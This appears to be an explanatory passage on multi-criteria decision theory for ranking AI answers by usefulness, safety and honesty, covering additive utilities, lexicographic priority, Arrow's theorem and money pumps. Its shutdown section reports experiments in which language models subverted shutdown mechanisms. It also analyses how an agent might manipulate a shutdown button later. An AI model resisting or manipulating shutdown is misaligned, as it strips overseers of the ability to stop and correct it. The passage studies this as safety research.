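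The Archimedean condition excludes infinitely large differences in value. Suppose that avoiding one minor risk is worth a point of usefulness, but avoiding any number of minor risks never outweighs a chance of killing the user. Now take an endless series of potentially fatal answers that avoid one minor risk, two, three and so on. Each is better than the last by the same amount, but none is as good as an answer that couldn't kill the user. No real number is large enough to represent the difference in value between a potentially fatal answer and a safe one. If there were only finitely many answers, a sufficiently large number would be enough.

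*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) derives an additive utility for the AI shutdown problem from mutual preferential independence. It then drops the Archimedean condition so that a shutdown instruction can take priority over any task.

The requirement that the ranking cover every combination is the hardest to meet for AI outputs. A request for a nerve agent may have no answer that is both fully useful and fully safe, so a reviewer would have to rank an answer that nobody could write. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, results for incomplete sets of combinations are not easy to obtain.

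### Using one value to measure another

The proof shows how ordinary comparisons can produce a cardinal scale. It uses a fixed difference on one dimension as the unit for measuring another, much as one can measure a rod by laying copies of a short stick end to end.

1. Choose a starting level of usefulness, u₀, a starting level of safety, s₀, and a higher level of usefulness, u₁. The step from u₀ to u₁ is the unit.
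2. Find the safety level s₁ at which (u₀, s₁) is exactly as good as (u₁, s₀). The step from s₀ to s₁ is then worth one unit too.
3. Find s₂ so that (u₀, s₂) is as good as (u₁, s₁), and continue in the same way to s₃ and beyond.
4. Use the step from s₀ to s₁ to mark off u₂, u₃ and so on. For example, (u₂, s₀) must be as good as (u₁, s₁).

If we give each level the value of its subscript, any two combinations with the same total should tie. The four steps of the construction guarantee some of these ties, but they don't guarantee that (u₂, s₁) and (u₁, s₂), which both total 3, are equally good.

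A third dimension solves the problem. Let the step from h₀ to h₁ in honesty also be worth one unit. By independence, we can exchange a step of usefulness for a step of honesty at any level of safety, so (u₂, s₁, h₀) ties with (u₁, s₁, h₁). We can also exchange a step of safety for a step of honesty at any level of usefulness, so (u₁, s₂, h₀) ties with (u₁, s₁, h₁). Therefore (u₂, s₁, h₀) and (u₁, s₂, h₀) are equally good.

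Choosing the starting levels and the unit fixes every other value, so we can change the functions only by multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding a separate constant to each. The exchange rate between dimensions is therefore part of the representation, although the judge never considered a lottery or said how strongly she preferred anything. The representation is unique only among sums, since the product of the functions' exponentials represents the same ranking.

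Bouyssou and Pirlot warn against reading the weights in a sum as the importance of each dimension. If a developer changes the safety scale from 0–10 to 0–100, the weight on safety must fall to a tenth of its old value to keep the same ranking, but safety hasn't become less important. Similarly, Morton argues that asking whether saving money or saving lives is more important has no clear meaning until we say how much money and how many lives.

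Analysts rarely use the four-step method. It requires people to identify exact ties between imaginary options, which they find difficult, and an error in one step affects later steps.

### Double cancellation

With only two dimensions, there is no third one to use as a go-between. In 1964, R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey added a condition called double cancellation. For all usefulness levels a, b and c, and all safety levels p, q and r,

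$$\text{if } (a,q) \succeq (b,p) \text{ and } (b,r) \succeq (c,q), \text{ then } (a,r) \succeq (c,p).$$

If scores are sums, each of the first two comparisons is an inequality between sums. When we add the two inequalities, the terms for b and q appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the third comparison. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) notes that double cancellation is necessary for an additive representation even without any other assumptions.

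If both dimensions are essential and restricted solvability holds, a ranking has an additive representation exactly when it is complete, transitive and independent, and satisfies double cancellation and the Archimedean condition. The Thomsen condition, a weaker form of double cancellation that covers only exact ties, can replace double cancellation here.

In *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, Debreu based his proof of the theorem on a geometrical result about three families of parallel lines. On a graph with usefulness and safety as axes, the families are the lines of equal usefulness, the lines of equal safety, and the curves that join equally good answers. An additive score exists if we can stretch and compress the axes until those curves become parallel straight lines.

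A small example shows that independence isn't enough. The table ranks nine answers from worst (1) to best (9).

| | Safety 1 | Safety 2 | Safety 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usefulness 1** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Usefulness 2** | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| **Usefulness 3** | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so more usefulness and more safety are always better, and each dimension is independent of the other. Suppose, though, that f(usefulness) + g(safety) represents the ranking. Writing each answer as (usefulness, safety), we have:

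- f(1) + g(2) > f(2) + g(1), because (1, 2) beats (2, 1)
- f(2) + g(3) > f(3) + g(2), because (2, 3) beats (3, 2)

Adding these inequalities and cancelling f(2) and g(2) gives f(1) + g(3) > f(3) + g(1). The sum therefore ranks (1, 3) above (3, 1), but the table ranks (3, 1) one place above (1, 3), so no sum can represent this ranking.

The reviewer values each step of safety more than the corresponding step of usefulness, yet she values the two steps of usefulness together more than the two steps of safety together. The ranking has no ties, so the Thomsen condition can't detect the problem.

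### Testing a finite set of answers

Even double cancellation isn't always enough to guarantee an additive score for a finite set. Without finely graded levels, we can't construct the equal steps that the proof needs, so we have to check longer cancellations too. The general condition is that, in any list of comparisons where every level of every dimension appears equally often on both sides, the left-hand answers can't all be at least as good as their counterparts with one strictly better. An additive score requires this because it gives the two sides equal totals. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot, completeness and this condition for lists of every length are together necessary and sufficient for an additive score, but no fixed maximum length is enough for all finite sets.

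Each comparison is a linear inequality in the unknown values of the levels, so a computer can use linear programming to determine quickly whether any values satisfy all the inequalities, without checking the lists one by one. For the nine answers above, there are six unknowns, and no values satisfy all the inequalities.

A method called UTA does this for human judgments. Someone ranks a few options she knows well, and UTA finds the additive functions with the smallest total error. If the error is zero, a sum fits her ranking. Otherwise, she may have made a mistake, the method may have approximated the functions too roughly, or her preferences may not be additive.

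A good fit can be weak evidence of additivity. There are 42 ways to rank the cells of a three-by-three grid without ties so that more is always better on both dimensions, and a sum fits 36 of them. The five ibuprofen answers can't reveal a failure of additivity, because some sum fits every complete, transitive ranking of them that respects Pareto dominance. So few of the answers share a level of usefulness or safety that we can choose the values for each level almost freely. To test for additivity, a developer should collect comparisons on a grid, where several answers share each level of usefulness and each level of safety.

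Finite data also doesn't fully determine the exchange rate. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of six combinations that stays the same whether one level is worth 1 or 2, with the scores of all other levels fixed. Two developers could therefore fit the same comparisons perfectly and disagree about a new answer.

### Risky outputs

Two functions can rank single answers identically but rank lotteries over those answers differently. The product of usefulness and safety and the sum of their logarithms are an example. A has a product of 24 and B+ has a product of 32, so a gamble with an even chance of each has an expected product of 28, the same as B's product. If we average the sums of logarithms instead, B scores higher than the gamble.

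Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out independence conditions for gambles in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), which Dodgson and colleagues describe as the first complete account of decision analysis with several criteria. Usefulness is utility independent of safety if the ranking of gambles over usefulness is the same at every fixed level of safety. This is stronger than preferential independence, which only concerns certain outcomes. Additive independence is stronger still, because it requires the ranking of gambles to depend only on the separate probabilities for each dimension, not on which levels occur together.

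For example, suppose half the answers from chatbot 1 are perfectly useful and perfectly safe, and the rest are useless and unsafe. Half the answers from chatbot 2 are perfectly useful but unsafe, and the rest are useless but perfectly safe. An answer from either chatbot has a 50% chance of being perfectly useful and a 50% chance of being perfectly safe, so additive independence requires us to consider the chatbots equally good.

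If usefulness and safety are each utility independent of the other, the utility function has the form

$$U = au + bs + (1 - a - b)us.$$

Here u and s are the separate utilities of usefulness and safety, scaled so that the worst level is 0 and the best is 1. The number a is the utility of a perfectly useful but completely unsafe answer, and b is the utility of a useless but perfectly safe one. If a and b add up to 1, the last term disappears and the function is additive. Otherwise, as long as neither a nor b is zero, we can write it in the multiplicative form

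$$1 + kU = (1 + kau)(1 + kbs), \qquad k = \frac{1-a-b}{ab}.$$

Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, so k is about 8.3. Chatbot 1 has an expected utility of 0.5, halfway between the best answer and the worst. Chatbot 2 has 0.25, the average of 0.2 and 0.3. The two values are complements, so each is worth more when the other is present. If a were 0.7 and b 0.8, either value alone would be nearly good enough. Chatbot 2 would have an expected utility of 0.75 and be the better choice.

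A developer can find a and b by the earlier method of comparing an answer with a gamble between the best and worst answers. With three or more dimensions, if every group of dimensions is utility independent of the rest, the utility must again be additive or multiplicative, and a single number k determines all the interactions.

These interactions can reverse the earlier comparison, in which an even mixture of A+ and B+ dominated C on average usefulness and safety. Suppose an answer is worthless if it is useless or completely unsafe. Then a and b are both zero, and utility is the product of u and s. If we divide the scores by 10 to get u and s, C has a utility of 0.30, while A+ has 0.27 and B+ has 0.32. The mixture averages 0.295, so C is slightly better.

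### Repairs when independence fails

Many decision analysts blame failures of independence on badly chosen dimensions, so they start by redefining the dimensions. Morton would replace the park and the swimming pool with a single criterion, access to facilities for exercise. A developer scoring AI answers could replace detail with two dimensions, how much an answer helps with a legitimate aim and how much it helps someone cause harm. More detail would then improve the score of instructions for descaling a kettle on the first dimension and worsen the score of instructions for a nerve agent on the second, so adding the scores may work.

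The new dimensions are harder to score. Labellers can count the steps in an answer, but to judge how much it helps with a legitimate aim, they need a view about who is asking and what that person will do next. If they instead gave a single score for "appropriate detail", they would be making the trade-off themselves, and the developer could no longer inspect or adjust it. Dodgson and colleagues add that a merged criterion helps only if it is independent of the others. They also suggest rejecting any option that falls below a minimum on some criterion. This can restore independence among the remaining options, but someone has to choose the minimum.

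Another repair is to use different functions for different types of request, so that detail counts in favour of an answer about kettles and against one about nerve agents. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) shows how general this approach is by treating a language model as a rule that assigns each prompt a lottery over answers. We can represent a ranking of such models by adding up expected rewards across prompts if and only if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence for lotteries. The reward for an answer can depend on the prompt in any way, so the theorem doesn't require detail to be good for every prompt.

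This repair needs separate data for each type of request, and dividing requests more finely leaves fewer comparisons per type. It also depends on recognising the type correctly. If someone disguises a dangerous request as a harmless one, the system will reward the detail it should penalise. Comparisons within each type don't show how much an improvement on harmless requests is worth compared with one on dangerous requests. Somebody has to judge that by comparing whole models that are better on one type and worse on the other.

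A developer can also keep the original dimensions and add interaction terms. If danger is 0 for a harmless request and 1 for a dangerous one, the score

$$\text{detail} - 2 \times \text{detail} \times \text{danger}$$

rises with detail in the first case and falls in the second. Health economists use an interaction when they calculate quality-adjusted life years by multiplying the length of a life by its quality. As Morton explains, a sum would be wrong because a life extension of zero length has no value, however good the person's health would be.

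But the number of terms grows quickly. Ten dimensions have 45 pairs, and 1,013 groups of two or more that could interact. A single weight also no longer describes how much a dimension counts, which makes the score harder to explain and check. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe an even more general model that combines the dimensions with any function that increases in each of them. For a finite set of outputs, it can represent every complete and transitive ranking in which each single dimension is independent of the rest, including the ranking of the nine answers that no sum could fit. But the model puts so few limits on the function that Bouyssou and Pirlot know of no applications in decision analysis. It also can't represent the reversal over detail.

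The Choquet integral is a more limited way to include interactions. With two dimensions, its weights depend on which score is higher. We could give 70% of the weight to an answer's lower score and 30% to its higher one, which penalises lopsided answers. C then gets 5.3, B+ 5.2, B 4.9, A+ 4.8 and A 4.5. The rule is an ordinary sum within the region where usefulness is higher and within the region where safety is higher. *Axiomatization of the Choquet integral for 2-dimensional heterogeneous product sets* (2015) constructs an additive representation on each region separately in its proof. Because the rule depends on which score is higher, a 5 for usefulness must be as good as a 5 for safety. Bouyssou and Pirlot consider this assumption much less natural when the criteria measure different things, and an ordinary additive representation doesn't need it.

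## Rules between Pareto dominance and a fixed weighted sum

Pareto dominance ranks only two of the ten pairs of ibuprofen answers. A weighted sum ranks every pair except ties, but someone must first decide exactly how much weight to give safety. A developer who can't defend an exact weight may still be able to rule out some weights as absurd, which can be enough to rank more pairs than dominance does.

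### A range of weights

One rule gives usefulness a weight of w and safety a weight of 1 − w, where w can take any value within a range. One answer is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high for every w in the range. It is better if it also scores higher for at least one w.

With w from 0.4 to 0.6, a point of safety is worth between two-thirds of a point and 1.5 points of usefulness. A+ leads B by 5 points of usefulness and trails it by 4 points of safety, so its overall lead is

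$$5w - 4(1 - w) = 9w - 4.$$

A+'s lead over B runs from −0.4 to 1.4, so the two are incomparable. If the range of w starts at 0.45 instead, the lead runs from 0.05 to 1.4, and A+ is better than B. A's lead over B is 8w − 4, which then runs from −0.4 to 0.8, so A and B stay incomparable.

| Range of w | Pairs the rule ranks |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | A+ above A, B+ above B (Pareto dominance) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | The same two, and both A+ and B+ above C |
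| 0.45 to 0.6 | The same four, and A+ above B |
| 0.5 only | Every pair, with A+ and B+ tied above A, B and C, which also tie |

Every score is linear in w, so we only need to check the two ends of the range. The rule is therefore a multi-utility representation with two functions. With more dimensions, we check the corners of the set of weights. Suppose a developer specifies only that safety counts at least as much as honesty, and honesty at least as much as usefulness. Then one output is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high on safety, on the sum of safety and honesty, and on the sum of all three.

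When the rule leaves two outputs unranked, a wider range of weights means that one must improve more to beat the other. With w from 0.4 to 0.6, A's usefulness would have to rise from 8 to 10, the top of the scale, for A to beat B. If the range starts at 0.45, a rise to about 8.9 is enough.

This rule is incomplete, but it is transitive and satisfies preferential independence. It also respects Pareto dominance, as long as the range includes a weight strictly between 0 and 1. If the scores are expected utilities, it satisfies independence for lotteries too.

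Unlike dominance, the rule requires that differences within each dimension be meaningful and that a point be worth the same at the top of a scale as at the bottom. The range of weights also depends on the units, as any weight does, so a range centred on a half isn't neutral. Its ends are as hard to defend as an exact weight. For example, A+ beats B only if the range starts at 4/9 or higher, and few reviewers could explain why the range should include 0.45 but not 0.44.

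A person who has to choose anyway may use a slightly different weight each time. Benavoli and colleagues model this by drawing the weight at random for each forced choice. Suppose the weight averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 0.5, A+ leads both A and B by half a point. But the reviewer always picks A+ over A, because A+ wins at every positive weight. She picks A+ over B only about 87% of the time, because B wins whenever the weight falls below 4/9. A single score with equal noise in every comparison would predict the same percentage for both pairs.

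### Lexicographic priority

Under lexicographic priority, a lower dimension counts only when the higher ones are tied. If safety comes first, the order is B+, B, C, A+, A.

When all scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum can rank answers by safety first and use usefulness only to break ties. In 11 × safety + usefulness, one point of safety outweighs the whole usefulness scale. But if safety can take any value from 0 to 10, no multiplier is large enough. With a multiplier of 11, an answer that is 0.01 points safer and 1 point less useful gets a lower total, and for any larger multiplier, a small enough difference in safety has the same effect.

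No real-valued function can represent this lexicographic ranking, as Debreu pointed out in 1954. Two numbers per output represent it exactly if the second is compared only when the first is tied. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) uses the ranking as its simplest example of preferences that need more than one reward function.

The ranking is complete, transitive and preferentially independent, but it isn't continuous. An answer with no usefulness beats one with usefulness 10 and safety 5 if its own safety is 5.1, 5.01 or 5.001, but loses if its safety is exactly 5.

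The usual objection is that the lower-priority dimension almost never counts. Among the five answers, usefulness decides only one pair out of ten, A+ against A, because both have a safety score of exactly 3. If A+ scored 2.99 on a finer scale, usefulness would decide nothing. Uncertainty makes this worse, because two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose top priority is "do not kill". Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so the robot could never drive to fetch a coffee.

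The usual fix is to add a threshold, so that a difference on a higher-priority dimension counts only if it is large enough. Hüyük and colleagues model clinicians' priorities this way. But a threshold on differences can produce cycles, as it did with A, C and B when safety gaps of 2 or less didn't count. Cycles are less of a problem for Hüyük and colleagues, who want to describe people's choices and don't assume those choices are transitive.

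A developer who needs a transitive ranking can apply the threshold to each answer separately. For example, safety might take priority only up to a score of 5, after which usefulness decides and any remaining safety difference breaks ties. B, B+ and C all reach 5, and C is the most useful of them, so the order is C, B+, B, A+, A. This rule can't cycle, because each answer's level of safety doesn't depend on which answer it is compared with. The drawback is that a small difference in safety at the threshold can override a large difference in usefulness. An answer with usefulness 10 and safety 4.9 ranks below one with usefulness 0 and safety 5.

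### An agent that must accept shutdown

Strict priority is more attractive when the higher-priority dimension is obedience to a shutdown instruction. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though system prompts are supposed to take precedence over a user's requests.

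In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a person tells an agent either to shut down or to keep running. The agent then chooses whether to shut down and how to do its task. It must never block a shutdown the person has asked for, or shut itself down when she hasn't asked. Preferences about shutdown and preferences about the task must also be mutually preferentially independent.

Independence makes the utility additive, with one term for being on or off and another for the task. Suppose the task term can vary by up to 10 points. To guarantee that the agent never blocks a shutdown, being off must be worth over 10 points more than being on. Guaranteeing that it never causes a shutdown requires the same margin in favor of being on, so no fixed pair of values can guarantee both.

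They therefore let the first term depend on the instruction, so that whichever state the person asks for gets a bonus of more than 10 points. A developer could get the same result by replacing the dimension "on or off" with "obeys or disobeys". One fixed additive utility would then meet all the requirements, much as choosing better dimensions solved the problem of detail in answers about kettles and nerve agents. So this part of the argument is about choosing the right dimension, and isn't an objection to additive scores in general.

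Benavoli and colleagues give obedience lexical priority by comparing acts first on obedience and then on the task. The agent always prefers an obedient act to a disobedient one, and among obedient acts it prefers the one that does the task better. A finite bonus for obedience can't guarantee this when an agent adds up the value of many tasks, because enough tasks will outweigh it. For example, a bonus of 25 points outweighs two tasks worth 10 points each but not three. An infinite bonus would make all obedient acts equally and infinitely good, so the agent would have no reason to do its task well.

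This step requires the total value of the tasks to be unlimited. If the developer caps that total at 100, or discounts later tasks enough that it never exceeds 100, a bonus of 101 has the same effect as lexical priority.

Benavoli and colleagues also doubt that an agent could reliably learn this utility from comparisons. If the data doesn't record which instruction the person gave, the agent learns whatever most of the examples favour. It would shut itself down unasked if most examples favoured shutdown, or resist shutdown if most favoured running. Benavoli and colleagues would instead build the priority into the agent and have it learn only the task values, but they leave open how to do this in a real system.

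They assume that the instruction is clear and that people make mistakes only about the task, never about whether to shut the agent down, which is plausible for a single shutdown button. They also argue that engineers can make the consequences of a shutdown manageable, as when a qualified pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. Strict priority is harder to apply to vaguer instructions, such as being harmless.

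The model also leaves out uncertainty about obedience. If some acts only made obedience more likely, an agent that ranked acts by the probability of obedience before considering task value would give up any amount of task value to raise that probability by one in a million.

Time is a more serious omission. An agent that stops when told to stop gets the same obedience score as one that continues when told to continue, so task performance breaks the tie. If an agent can get more done by running for longer, it will prefer a future in which nobody tells it to stop, and may try to bring it about. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model time, and cite Thornley's observation that an agent may accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.

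### Counting dimensions

A developer could also treat all dimensions equally and call one answer better than another if it wins on more of them. This uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no exchange rate. But majority rule can cycle, as it did earlier and does again with these three new answers.

| Answer | Usefulness | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 |
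| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Preferring whichever of two outputs wins on more dimensions can produce a cycle. Suppose X beats Y on usefulness and safety, Y beats Z on usefulness and honesty, and Z beats X on safety and honesty. Counting also ignores the size of each win. If Y's honesty score rose from 3 to 10, X would still beat Y by two dimensions to one.

### Arrow's theorem with dimensions as voters

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't specific to majority rule. His theorem is about voters, but in 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause replaced the voters with dimensions to apply it to a single person with conflicting criteria, such as Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast.

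Suppose there are at least three outputs and a finite number of dimensions, and each dimension gives a complete and transitive ranking of the outputs. We want a rule that combines these rankings into an overall ranking and satisfies four conditions.

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every combination of rankings.
- **Pareto.** If every dimension ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking.
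- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall ranking of x and y depends only on how each dimension ranks x and y.
- **Ordering.** The overall ranking is complete and transitive.

Arrow's theorem states that any such rule has a dictator, a single dimension whose strict preferences always carry over to the overall ranking.

The scores of X, Y and Z illustrate the main step of the proof. Suppose an output that scores higher on both usefulness and safety is always better overall. X scores higher than Y on both, so X is better than Y. Now compare X with Z. If X is better, the overall ranking follows usefulness alone, because Z scores higher on safety and honesty. If X isn't better, then Z is at least as good as X by completeness, and so better than Y by transitivity. The ranking of Z over Y then follows safety alone, because Y scores higher on usefulness and honesty.

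A further argument extends this from one pair of outputs to all pairs, so any group of two or more dimensions that always prevails contains a smaller group that also always prevails. All the dimensions together prevail under the Pareto condition, and repeating the step eventually leaves a single dimension that always prevails.

Lexicographic priority satisfies all four conditions, with the top dimension as dictator. The fairness objection to dictatorship in voting doesn't apply to value dimensions, and a dictator may be exactly what we want for shutdown instructions. It is much less attractive for drug advice, where a trivial gain in safety would be enough to rank a useless answer above a useful one.

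A developer applies the same rule to answers to a huge number of prompts, and many different combinations of rankings will turn up among them. This supports assuming an unrestricted domain, even though the scores of any particular set of outputs are fixed.

The step with X, Y and Z uses completeness once, to conclude that Z is at least as good as X if X isn't better than Z. Without completeness, the two could be incomparable. But John Weymark showed in 1984 that Arrow's other conditions still imply an oligarchy if the overall ranking must be transitive but can be incomplete. An oligarchy is a group of dimensions for which x is better than y overall whenever every member ranks x above y. Each member also has a veto, so if even one ranks x above y, then y can't be better than x overall.

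If every dimension belongs to the oligarchy, x can be better than y only if it is at least as good on all of them, which is almost the same as Pareto dominance. Dimensions outside the oligarchy can't decide between x and y when those inside it rank the two in opposite orders. Rules that use only the order of the scores therefore offer few options between Pareto dominance and dictatorship by a single dimension.

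### Information that escapes the theorem

Sets of weights avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem because they use the size of the differences between answers. With w from 0.45 to 0.6, A+ beats B. If A+'s usefulness fell from 9 to 5, it would still be more useful and less safe than B, but B would beat A+. Arrow's independence condition rules out this reversal because the order of the two answers on each dimension hasn't changed.

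Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that with cardinal scales, there must still be a dictator if the unit of each scale is arbitrary and nothing connects one scale to another. An exact exchange rate between the units is enough to avoid this. Sen also studied the intermediate case, in which we know only a range of rates, and called it partial comparability.

Other kinds of information work too, and they favour different answers.

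| What we know about the scores | A rule this allows | Result for the five answers |
|---|---|---|
| A point of usefulness is worth a point of safety | Add the scores | A+ and B+ tie for first, then A, B and C tie |
| The weight on usefulness is between 0.45 and 0.6 | Require a higher sum at every weight, apart from ties | A+ above A, B and C; B+ above B and C |
| A 5 for usefulness is as good as a 5 for safety, and so on for each level | Compare the lower scores, then the higher ones | C, B+, B, A+, A |
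| Each scale has a meaningful zero | Multiply the scores | B+, C, B, A+, A |

Multiplying safety and usefulness scores requires no exchange rate between their units. Scoring safety from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 would multiply every product by ten and leave the order unchanged. But zero must mean a complete absence of safety or usefulness, and an answer that scores zero on either ranks no higher than one that scores zero on both.

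A developer can't get any of this information from the rankings on each dimension and needs further judgments, such as how much usefulness a reviewer would give up for a particular gain in safety.

### From impossibility to uncertainty

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) draws on impossibility theorems from population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people. Every complete ranking of populations seems to violate some strong moral intuition, so he argues that AI systems which make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have a partial order, or a probability distribution over several complete orders, instead of maximising a utility function. He mentions Arrow's theorem only in passing, and says its conditions may not apply to AI systems.

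Eckersley turns the impossibility theorems into theorems about uncertainty. Suppose no complete ranking can satisfy all n requirements. Then every ranking the system considers violates at least one, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and some requirement has a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. If the system doesn't reject any requirement outright, it must also be uncertain about at least two, because if only one were ever violated, every ranking would violate it, which amounts to rejecting it.

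Both results apply to the cycle in which X must be better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. A system could assign a probability of one-third to each of the orders X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Each order violates exactly one requirement, so each requirement has a one-third chance of being violated. No other probabilities would make the highest of these three chances lower. A partial order could instead rank X above Y and leave the other two pairs open. It couldn't also rank Y above Z, because transitivity would then put X above Z and contradict the third requirement.

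The main reply is that the theorems don't depend on completeness. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no transitive ranking of populations can meet five plausible conditions, even if the ranking is incomplete. Under one condition, if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. Under another, adding any number of people with good lives is at least as good as adding some particular number of people with terrible lives. Each condition requires a definite verdict, so calling the populations incomparable also violates it.

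This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a partial order satisfies all the intuitions at once. Eckersley's own result leaves at least two of them uncertain, so he also has to claim that leaving two uncertain is better than rejecting one. That is plausible if the system can hand the decision to a person, but less so if it has to act immediately.

In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius examines whether incomparability might block the following argument. Suppose that for any population with good lives, a sufficiently larger one with slightly lower welfare is better. Repeating this step leads to a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, and transitivity makes it better than the original. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He later suggested that the quality of people's lives conflicts with the quantity of welfare, so neighbouring populations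 in the sequence are only "imprecisely equally good". That relation isn't transitive, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

Arrhenius thinks this proposal might work if each step loses some of the best things in life. But the later populations might contain just as much art and friendship as the first, with far more pain. And the proposal blocks the argument only by rejecting the argument's premise that some larger population is always better. He adds that other arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion are harder to block.

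A defender of uncertain rankings can appeal to vagueness instead. In *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) considers vagueness about value a promising way to escape the impossibility theorems, or at least to limit their effects. If "better" has several permissible precise meanings, as Broome holds, each of Arrhenius's conditions could be true on some of them, so none would be definitely false. But the conditions still couldn't all be true on the same meaning, so a system that used one precise meaning to make a decision would violate at least one of them.

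## Choosing one output from a partial ranking

A chatbot has to send one answer to the ibuprofen question, even if its ranking leaves several answers undominated, meaning that no other answer ranks above them. Even an incomplete ranking of finitely many outputs has at least one undominated output if it is transitive, because moving from each output to a better one must eventually stop. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that the small-improvement argument and its relatives need not threaten the possibility of rational choice. But a developer still has to decide which outputs to shortlist and how the system should pick one of them.

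### Maximality and E-admissibility

Maximality allows any output that no other available output beats. Under Pareto dominance, the shortlist is A+, B+ and C. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) applies a similar idea to planning, with drone delivery as the example. Its strategies guarantee an undominated outcome even when an opponent with opposite preferences tries to prevent it.

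E-admissibility allows an output only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one admissible weight. If usefulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the three undominated answers score:

- A+: 3 + 6w
- B+: 8 − 4w
- C: 5 + w

C scores at least as high as A+ only if w is at most 0.4, and at least as high as B+ only if w is at least 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, so C is never best. A+ is best when w is 0.5 or more, and B+ when it is 0.5 or less.

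Maximality keeps C because it scores higher than A+ under some weights and higher than B+ under others. A developer who records only which pairs are unranked therefore can't tell that C is never best. The rules give different results for C only if the range of weights extends below 0.4 and above 0.6. With w from 0.4 to 0.6, A+ and B+ both beat C, so maximality rejects it too.

If there is a correct weight but we don't know it, C is a good hedge, although it is certainly not the best answer. C is at most 3 points behind the best answer at any weight from 0 to 1, while A+ and B+ can each be 5 points behind. This defence of C is weaker if the system can randomise, because an even mixture of A+ and B+ has higher average usefulness and safety than C.

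The case against C also depends on a point of safety being worth the same at every level. C ranks first under a rule that compares the lower scores first, and under some sums of curved functions of the scores. If we admit every complete ranking that respects dominance, every undominated output comes first in at least one of them, and the two rules give the same shortlist.

### Shortlisting in batches

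A system that generates many candidate answers may compare them in batches. A rule is path independent if the way it divides the candidates doesn't affect the final shortlist. If K(S) is the set of outputs that the rule keeps from S, the condition is

$$K(S \cup T) = K(K(S) \cup T).$$

Benavoli and colleagues call this a minimal requirement of rationality and note that both maximality and E-admissibility satisfy it for finite sets. Under maximality, if an output is eliminated from its batch, another output that beats it stays on the shortlist. By transitivity, that other output also beats everything the eliminated one beats. Under E-admissibility, the best output overall at any given weight is also the best in its own batch at that weight, so it always reaches the final comparison.

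A system that keeps only one arbitrary pick from each batch is not path independent. Suppose it compares A+ with B, finds neither better, and keeps B. It then compares B with A, again finds neither better, and keeps A. It has returned A although A+, the better output, was available. If it had kept both A+ and B, it would have eliminated A.

### The money-pump argument for completeness

The same sequence can occur as a series of trades. An agent has A+, and a trader offers to swap it for B. Neither is better, so the agent may accept. The trader then offers A in exchange for B, which the agent may also accept for the same reason. If it accepts both trades, it ends with A, which is worse than the A+ it started with.

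In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses trades like these to argue that rational preferences must be complete. The argument is weaker than the one about stamps, because the agent doesn't prefer making either swap to declining it and could stop at B. Gustafsson therefore begins by arguing that the first swap is a mistake.

1. It is irrational to end up knowingly with A when you could have kept A+ for free.
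2. If a series of choices is irrational and the preferences behind it are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. A+ is no longer available, and only the options that remain should matter.
4. So the first swap is irrational if the agent goes on to make the second.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does later, so the first swap is irrational even if the agent stops at B.

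An agent that accepts this reasoning avoids any step that might lead to something worse than it can have now and can't lead to anything better. This caution protects it from the two swaps, but Gustafsson designs another series of offers that exploits the caution.

To apply it here, we need one more answer, A−, which is A with a muddled schedule. A− scores 7 for usefulness and 3 for safety. The agent starts with A+ and knows all four offers in advance.

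| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It gets A and the offers end | It goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | It gets A− and the offers end | It goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | It gets B+ and the offers end | It goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | It gets B | It keeps A+ |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer. At offer 4, A+ and B are incomparable, so it might choose either. At offer 3, declining could therefore lead to B, which is worse than B+, and couldn't lead to anything better than B+, so a cautious agent would accept B+. At offer 2, the agent is therefore choosing between A− and B+, and might choose either. At offer 1, declining could lead to A−, which is worse than A, and couldn't lead to anything better than A. The agent therefore accepts A, although it could have kept A+ by declining every offer.

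The argument requires that if two options stay incomparable when one gets slightly worse, they also stay incomparable after some worsening of the other. The ibuprofen answers meet this condition because A+ and B+ remain incomparable if we replace either with its weaker version.

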